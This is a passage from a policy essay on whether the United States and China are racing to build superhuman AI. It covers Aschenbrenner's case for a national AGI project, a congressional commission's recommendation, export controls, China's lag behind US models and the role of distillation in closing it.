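| | If officials seek superhuman AI | If they want an industry and a weapon | The record to December 2026 |
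|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Systems beyond human ability | A lead, and fast adoption | Dominance and adoption |
| Programmes | A dedicated project with targets for capability | Purchases, computing power and tools for science | Seven Pentagon projects and the Genesis Mission |
| Leading developers | Officials guard them closely or take them over | Officials treat them as suppliers they can replace | Biden ordered protection from spies; Hegseth excluded Anthropic |
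| Answer to warnings | The danger is real, but a rival's system would be worse | The danger is exaggerated | Mostly that it is exaggerated; Hegseth and Johnson allow for some risk |

The industry-and-weapon reading fits every row better, though not perfectly. Trump's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" also supports it a little, because a president who expected machines to surpass people soon would have some reason to keep a separate word for them. He told reporters that the technology was bigger than the industrial revolution and the internet, and that "artificial intelligence" sounded like fake news, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Tom's Hardware inferred that he thought AI had a branding problem.

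Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's line about winning AI, next to the commission's proposal for an AGI programme, as part of a narrative in which the two powers are already racing. They discuss the dangers of that race as dangers of a race to AGI or superintelligence. The commission did ask for AGI, but Trump's line is about AI, and someone thinking of market share and drones could just as naturally have said it.

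Two things should limit confidence in the rival reading. Both Biden's memorandum and Hegseth's strategy have classified annexes, so the public documents are not enough to rule out a secret programme. A programme large enough to compete with the companies would need computing power and expertise that, as Biden noted, are mostly in private hands.

Government officials do not all believe the same thing. Biden's staff wanted to know whether models could build other dangerous models. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied to the executives in September that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He may have been mocking them, but the advice makes sense only if they could build superintelligence. He also wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending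 that they needed permission. In Chalmers's terms, Sacks accepted disinclination and declined active prevention. If he held the first three premises of the argument, he should have said that the companies had to build superintelligence before China did, but he did not argue this.

If the rival reading is right, the premise that governments want superhuman AI is false for the United States in 2026. The country might still not forgo the technology, because doing so would also mean stopping private companies. American companies can build superhuman AI while the government focuses on other things, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule would then bring it into the armed forces.

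But a government that goes ahead because it doesn't believe in the danger is less predictable than one that goes ahead after weighing it. An accident or a frightening demonstration could change its mind, as the cybersecurity fears of June did on a small scale. The Straits Times expected an event of this kind to force American regulation. An official who comes to believe that superintelligence is possible may instead decide that the United States must have it first.

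Congress may change sooner than the White House. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, after an election year in which AI was a major issue, according to the Associated Press. In September Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow the pace of development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. If such a pause became law and lasted, the United States would be forgoing the step on which the forecast of an intelligence explosion depends. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a pause would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

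## The case for a national AGI project and the language of a race

Neither Biden nor Trump publicly ordered anyone to build superhuman AI, but other Americans with some influence in Washington have urged the government to build it. They argue that the United States is in a race with China that it must win. If they are describing what both governments already want, their argument supports the premise that states want superhuman AI for their security. But talk of a race can also help start one. In that case, some of the pressure on governments comes from their own advisers and could ease if the advice changed.

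### Aschenbrenner's argument

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wider public in June 2024. In his essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that OpenAI's models had advanced from roughly the ability of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4, and he thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected a hundred million such systems to take over AI research and make ten years' progress in one, leading to superintelligence by 2030.

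Governments would care about superintelligence because of what it could do for weapons research. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage it could give to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition and Iraq had armies of similar size, but he put the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argued that billions of automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expected a country with that lead to be able to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones, or shooting them down with mass-produced interceptors.

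Rendall and colleagues cite people who dispute this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these defenses. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

Aschenbrenner also worried about spies, and they were his main reason for wanting the government involved. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. Spies could also steal the methods for building the next model, which he estimated could be worth as much to China as ten times the computing power, or more. In his essay on the laboratories' security, he reports one expert's view that China could probably steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority, even after a crash effort by the company to protect them. Reducing the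 chance of theft to below 10% would take something like a government project, with vetted staff and guarded data centres cut off from outside networks.

He had other reasons. He didn't want chief executives to command such a powerful weapon, and he thought competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period. In *The Project* he imagined the leading laboratories merging, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

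### Why he dismissed a treaty

Aschenbrenner took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and he wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years partly so that it could use some of that time for safety. With a lead of only two months, he expected both countries to race ahead without caution. But he called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to try.

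He contrasted this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first to cheat could threaten everyone else. He thought a ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness. He proposed instead that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would share in the peaceful benefits and keep control of its own affairs in return for not building superintelligence itself.

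The argument about breakout depends on how dangerous superhuman AI looks to the state that would break the agreement. A state that sees a high enough risk of losing control would rather have no superhuman AI at all than build its own, so it would not want to break out even if it were certain to get away with it. It might still do so, but only because it suspected its partner of being less worried. So even if both governments take the risk seriously, Aschenbrenner's claim holds only if at least one of them thinks the risk is fairly small or fears that the other does.

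He also wrote that his main claim was descriptive, that there would be a government project whether or not it was a good idea. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong. But little of what the government had publicly done by December 2026 suggests that such a project is coming. It had expelled one of the leading laboratories from the Pentagon's supply chain and left the others to police themselves under a voluntary accord. An administration preparing to merge the laboratories into a national defence project would be very unlikely to do either.

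### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, called for something similar. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members, from both parties, voted for the report.

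The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and provide the money. It also said the secretary of defence should give AI supplies a "DX rating", which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. The commission did not say how much the programme should cost or how anyone would control what it built.

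The commission's definition of AGI was confused. It described systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part could describe AGI as most people use the term, but the second describes superhuman AI. Read literally, the recommendation is a public request by an American government body for what the argument says governments want. However, the commission can only advise, so its vote shows what 12 appointees thought Congress should do.

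The commission had heard 59 witnesses at six hearings, mostly on other subjects, from Taiwan to unsafe consumer goods. The recommendation appears in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which makes a strong case that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily on it. The evidence on China's progress is more mixed. The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and the commission cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors.

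None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them in the recommendations. Yet Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These mistakes suggest that the commission had little expert help on AI, though they don't affect the case about China.

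Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave a better defence of it in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than thought. On this view the missing evidence doesn't matter, because the programme is meant to protect against Chinese progress that Americans can't see.

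But a Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States, and with better evidence, since an American commission had publicly asked for a race. Each country would then be arming because of what it assumed about the other. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

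Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control. He accepted that there were risks along the way, but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. This is almost word for word the comparison premise. He didn't consider the possibility that neither would have it.

### What came of it

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was busy with the budget, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. The closest thing to a national AGI project that the executive branch has publicly launched is the Genesis Mission, Trump's platform for scientific research.

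The commission's own staff have since given a different account of what China is doing. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission's research working group, Luong (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, openly available models through factories and the rest of the economy. She expects any Chinese lead to come from wide use rather than a single breakthrough. She also notes that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in official documents to broadly capable AI, which needn't match human intelligence. American readers could therefore easily mistake "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan for an announcement that China has joined the race.

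Luong still expects the rivalry over AI to shape the balance of power for decades. But a contest over who uses AI most widely gives the United States much less reason for a crash programme to build AGI first. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or fell back on it because American export controls had limited its supply of chips.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics think the race is largely a story that technology companies have helped to spread. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, titled a paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, whose subtitle describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the race. Rendall and colleagues cite that study to support their view that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.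 They don't think China is yet bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they warn against provoking it.

Many of the people who talk about a race have something to gain. The commission's programme would have sent public money to AI, cloud and data centre companies. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's new chief lobbyist, told a Washington think tank in November 2024 that the country faced a "compute gap", according to Lovely. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Military writers have also adopted the language of a race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which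 the "Free World" could win the AGI race and survive it.

A race can be real even if companies profit from saying so. Arms manufacturers profited from warnings about Germany in the 1930s, and Germany was in fact rearming. There is plenty of evidence of real competition in AI. *Red Lines*, a think-tank report from June 2026, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they sell at prices meant to undercut American companies. Luong found that Chinese laboratories dramatically narrowed the gap with the best American models in 2025.

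These facts establish that there is a race for customers and better models, but not that either government is trying to be first to superhuman AI. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for both.

It is harder to tell whether the talk has changed what governments do. The order of events fits the critics' account, since the idea circulated in Silicon Valley, Aschenbrenner published it, and a commission recommended it within months. But Kuiken and his colleagues already had strong views about China and might have proposed the programme anyway. By September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown, and Trump turned them down that month, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. That is hard to reconcile with the view that companies control the argument. Companies may have helped to teach it to politicians and then been unable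 to take it back, but politicians may also have believed it all along.

The effect on China is similarly doubtful. Aschenbrenner never claimed that China was already racing. He thought the Communist Party probably had not yet understood what AGI would mean, and would work it out from visible leaps in capability and revenue. If so, American speeches make little difference. The commission's history of Chinese policy gives him some support. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" when Google's AlphaGo program beat the country's best Go player in May 2017, and the government published its national AI plan two months later. This suggests that Chinese officials were reacting to AlphaGo's win. However, they would almost certainly notice a national AGI project, so it could influence them even if speeches do not.

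The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, asked what the United States would do if it won the race. If it built AGI a year before China could, he argued, China would see that AGI was possible and begin an emergency effort, leaving the United States about a year to use its lead. Gwern listed some options, including hacking Chinese AI programmes, bombing them, licensing the technology to China, and simply enjoying a year of fast economic growth. He doubted that supporters of a race had chosen any of them. Aschenbrenner, however, proposes offering China a deal from a position of strength. For this to work, China would have to believe that it had lost and that the United States would keep its promises, and the United States would need a long enough lead to persuade it.

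### Whether a government acts as one

The argument's last premise, that governments act on their reasons for building superhuman AI, assumes that the United States acts as a single agent. The commission's recommendation was a small test of this. An official body gave the reasons and asked for a policy to match, but Congress did not take it up in the following months, and Trump's Genesis Mission had a different aim. Different parts of the government wanted different things, and no simple calculation about China would have predicted the result.

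Aschenbrenner's own examples also suggest that governments act late and unevenly, even when they have strong reasons to act. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full programme did not begin until December. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in the Covid pandemic, when officials dismissed the danger and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks.

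He used these cases to argue that the government will suddenly start taking AGI seriously. That may be right, but we can't infer from the Covid case how it will respond. In March 2020, American officials spent money, but they also shut much of the country down. A frightened government might start a crash programme to build superhuman AI, or it might order the laboratories to stop.

### What the public wants

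Voters are another reason not to treat a government as a single calculating agent. In a democracy, they could push the government towards restraint even if its security officials wanted to race. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that policy, but Roussel and colleagues add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. They also cite surveys from 2023, including a YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and another in which about 60% supported the institute's proposal for a six-month pause.

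These majorities support only a conditional or short halt. Someone who wants superintelligence to wait until it is safe may still want it afterwards, so the answers don't show support for renouncing it. The statement about safety and control, as Roussel and colleagues report it, also doesn't mention China, so people may have imagined everyone stopping together. A good test would tell a random half of the sample that China would carry on. If support for a halt fell sharply in that half, the cadets at West Point would have been right about the public as well as the government. If support held up, a politician could propose stopping first without expecting voters to punish them for it.

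The congressional elections of November 2026 are weaker evidence than the polls. AI was a major issue in the election year, but people who worry about their jobs or the electricity used by data centres can support the same candidate as people who fear losing control of AI. The results also don't show whether any of these voters would still want to stop developing superintelligence if China kept going.

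## Whether China would build it if the United States stopped

For the United States, the rival in the replacement premise is China. If American companies stopped, China might still build superhuman AI, provided its government wanted the technology (or at least allowed companies to build it) and Chinese laboratories could manage without American models to learn from. There is little public evidence about what the government wants. The much larger body of evidence about what the laboratories can do suggests that an American halt would slow them considerably but probably not stop them.

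### What the Chinese government asks for

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its "AI+" programme. The guidelines set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described the programme as a way to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. These goals fit the strategy of widespread use that Luong described, and China could meet them with systems no more capable than those of 2026.

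China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, is mostly about international cooperation, including on safety and on access to AI for poorer countries. A year later China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China pitched the organization to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. A government planning to keep superintelligence for itself would have little reason to sincerely promise to share AI. But the promise is easy to make, and it doesn't commit China to forgo anything.

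Chinese military writers use more warlike language. They expect the "informationised" warfare of networks and precision missiles to be replaced by "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps commanders make decisions and controls unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as approaching. Like the Pentagon's seven projects, intelligentised warfare doesn't require superhuman AI.

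Researchers connected to the Chinese armed forces want the abilities of the best American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* examines Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Some of the papers are about how to avoid detection, and much of that work comes from people affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers want to copy step-by-step reasoning, where American laboratories have their clearest lead. This is good evidence that the Chinese military wants to keep up, but weaker evidence that it wants to be first, because distillation can only copy what someone else has already built.

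### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him approvingly and add that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange in a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

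China's handling of American chips also suggests that it is not in a race. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that expected the next few years to be decisive would probably have taken the chips. However, Roytburg notes that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September. Beijing seems to want access to American chips without depending on them, which suggests that it is planning for a long competition.

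People who think a race is beginning cite statements by company leaders. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a road map whose last stage was AI that improves itself and surpasses humans. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would match the then-current American frontier by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing laboratory Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. But executives have investors and customers to impress, and Tang was talking about catching up with existing models.

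American intelligence agencies also see a national strategy. Their 2025 threat assessment, which Just Security quotes, concluded that China almost certainly aims to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". A country could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap models to everyone, which is roughly what one would expect from the AI+ programme and the new international organisation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

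The public evidence better supports the view that China is not racing to build superintelligence, though a secret programme would leave little public trace. But even without a race, China could build superhuman AI if the United States stopped. Its government would only have to let Chinese companies build it, as the US government lets American companies.

The Chinese government is better placed to stop Chinese companies, as the H200 episode suggests, although 80,000 Hours reports that the companies got round the problem by buying more than a million gaming and design cards that fell just under the American export limits. Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so building superhuman AI might require state money and therefore a decision by the state.

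Nobody knows how an American halt would affect China's decision. Because the United States would be giving up a valuable lead, Chinese officials might take the halt as a sign that the danger was real. They might instead suspect a trick, or see their best chance in decades to overtake the United States.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have reached the same levels an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

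More recent estimates differ because they measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On 3 December 2026, the best such model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and an Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a figure from one date can mislead.

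In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its tests, six to seven months behind. Chinese models may also do better on tests than in use. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who reported the same figures, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

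These comparisons cover only released models. American laboratories often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. That adjustment raises Raschka's estimate of the lead from three months to about five, and Epoch AI's from seven to about nine.

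A state that stopped for good would lose even the longest of these leads. The length of the lead matters more if the halt is temporary. It also matters whether the lead would shrink by a full month for each month of the halt, which depends on where Chinese progress comes from.

### Chips and export controls

The United States has a much larger lead in the computing power used to train and run AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap between the leading laboratories is wider. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

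Estimates of China's computing power are uncertain. Analysts measure it in "H100 equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million in April 2026, but described that number as reliable only to within a factor of ten. Later in the year, the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

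Export controls cause much of the shortage. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. Since December 2024 the United States has also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

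Electricity does not make up for China's shortage of chips, although China generates about twice as much as the United States. Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, and its limit is chips, not power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Qian argues that talent doesn't make up for the shortage either. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

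China gets much of its compute from American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of the total by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and fly home with it.

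The United States has both loosened and tightened its restrictions on these chips. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in January 2026, he imposed a 25% tariff and limited Nvidia's shipments there to half of what it sells to American customers (Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). By November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. Zhipu reportedly delayed its next models as a result, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the capability gap could grow to nine months.

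Even effective controls may not stop China from building one very capable system. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many copies or serve a large market. The replacement premise is about whether China could build superhuman AI at all, so controls weaken it less than the sixteenfold gap suggests. Controls matter more for an intelligence explosion, because a country short of chips can't run millions of AI researchers at once, even if its model is good enough to do the research.

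### What Chinese laboratories take from American ones

Chinese models are surprisingly good given how little compute their developers have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with few chips to keep up. It can develop better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or use their models to train its own, which is called distillation. Replication and distillation can bring it close to the frontier, but it can overtake its rivals only by innovating faster.

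Distillation works because frontier laboratories now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from what succeeds. This expensive process takes up more than half of American firms' computing, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of the expense by training on the finished solutions. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 800,000 examples from its own strongest model to train a small one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

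Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

Chinese laboratories can also follow the leaders by learning from papers and blog posts which methods work, or by waiting a few months and buying the same specialised training data for less. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also lists industrial espionage as a method.

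The Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead was about 6.5 months, and the institute attributed the difference to distillation, using experiments such as DeepSeek's to check the size of the effect. ChinaTalk reaches a similar result for drafting as a whole, estimating that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

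The distillation explanation is suspect because it accounts for the missing months so exactly that it leaves no room for Chinese laboratories to be more efficient than American ones. ChinaTalk answers that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements, and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. But DeepSeek's efficiency was a real advance, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin.

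Several people who have studied particular Chinese models think distillation matters less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* found that one set of campaigns reported by Anthropic had "very mixed" effects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, but was nowhere near the whole explanation for its gains. Many of those gains came from the model's size. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that independent laboratories need distillation much more than those inside big technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Its evidence was that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, so the argument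 now looks weaker.

A better test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation is under way. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the institute is right and the measures last, Chinese models should fall several months further behind in 2027. If the gap stays the same, either Chinese developers depend less on distillation than the institute thought or they have found new ways to copy. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. It also has a stake in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip controls.

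### What an American halt would do to China

The institute's figures give a rough rule. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. The rule is crude, because it assumes that the past relation between compute and capability will hold. Applied to changes that either country might make, it gives these effects on the American lead once they have worked through:

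| Change | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| American laboratories give up half their compute | About 3 months shorter |
| American laboratories give up three-quarters of their compute | About 6.5 months shorter |
| Chinese laboratories lose two-thirds of their compute | About 5 months longer |
| Chinese laboratories can no longer distil | About 6.5 months longer |

The United States could therefore slow down quite a lot without falling behind, especially if it also enforced its chip controls. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If laboratories kept building but held each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would also wait longer for new models to copy, and the lead might not shrink at all. The lead depends partly on how fast the leader goes, so democracies may be able to slow down by more than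 their lead, contrary to the argument Qian quotes from Dario Amodei.

After a complete halt, Chinese laboratories could go on copying existing American models until they caught up, perhaps six to nine months later, unless companies withdrew those models from sale. They would then have nothing better to copy. If compute were all that mattered, they would reach each new level about 13 months after American laboratories would have reached it. They would probably take longer, because they would also have lost the world's largest source of new methods. I know of no estimate of how much longer.

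China's lag behind the United States weakens the premise that China would build superhuman AI if the United States stopped, but only for short halts. In a one-year halt, the chance that China would build it before the Americans resumed is probably low, since Chinese laboratories would spend most of the year getting to where the Americans had stopped. In a halt of several decades, a lag of a year or even five would make little difference, and only unwillingness in Beijing, an agreement or some form of compulsion would keep China from building it.

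In the earlier illustration, a state with a 90% chance of being first and a 30% risk of losing control does better by building only if its rival's chance of success is above 43%. China's chance could easily be below that threshold if the United States halted for one year and above it if the halt lasted thirty.

A halt in the United States could also send more American chips to China. Export controls now cost Nvidia little, because American customers will buy any chip that doesn't go to China. After a halt, many of those customers might need fewer new chips. Nvidia, whose chief executive already campaigns to sell to China, would then have a much stronger reason to do so, and large sales could make up for what China lost when the American frontier stopped advancing.

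American officials may not accept any of this reasoning. On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. If governments act on what they fear their rivals can do, the premise that China would build advanced AI if the United States stopped could keep influencing American policy even if it were false for the halt under discussion.

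### The view from Beijing and other capitals

The replacement premise is much easier for a Chinese official to accept. If China stopped, American companies would lose a competitor but almost nothing they need to build superhuman AI. They have the chips and the best models, and Trump has refused to slow them down. They depend on Chinese people, who make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, but a halt in China wouldn't make those researchers leave.

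China also has less to gain by acting on the premise, because it is behind. With the values in the earlier illustration and a rival certain to succeed, building improves the expected result by about 25 points for a state with a 90% chance of being first, but by less than 3 points for a state with a 10% chance. A Chinese crash programme probably would not prevent an American victory. This calculation counts only who is first, though, and coming second could still bring China large economic and military benefits. Staying close behind could also make sense for China, in case the United States runs into trouble or stops.

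Countries other than the United States and China matter less for now. Together they account for only about 18% of the compute delivered since 2022, based on Bogaart and colleagues' figures. But Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A company trying to escape an American ban could also move to a third country or train in a data centre there.

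Most of the possible hosts depend on American chips and are open to American pressure. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This pressure may not work indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and many more countries could then replace a state that had stopped.

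## Whether a rival's superhuman AI is worse than one's own

If a state stops and its rival builds superhuman AI, the state has reason to regret stopping only if it would have preferred its own system. The comparison premise is that the state would have preferred its own. In the earlier illustration, the state's own AI was worth −16 and its rival's −44. Those values depend on the assumptions that a rival's success would be bad and that both sides were equally likely to lose control, both of which are open to doubt.

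### Decisive strategic advantage

A rival's AI would be most harmful if it gave the rival a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined this as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". People who expect AGI to provide such an advantage mostly argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that its owner would turn faster research and economic growth into military power that rivals couldn't match.

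Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to one state using AI to conquer another. James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In the past, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's population, but a nuclear state can do that harm without defeating the army first. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another, unless AI also took away the other's ability to retaliate.

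AI might do that by helping to destroy the weapons, cut them off from their commanders or shoot them down in flight. Fearon thinks a defender could counter each of these.

| Route | What AI would contribute | Fearon's countermeasures |
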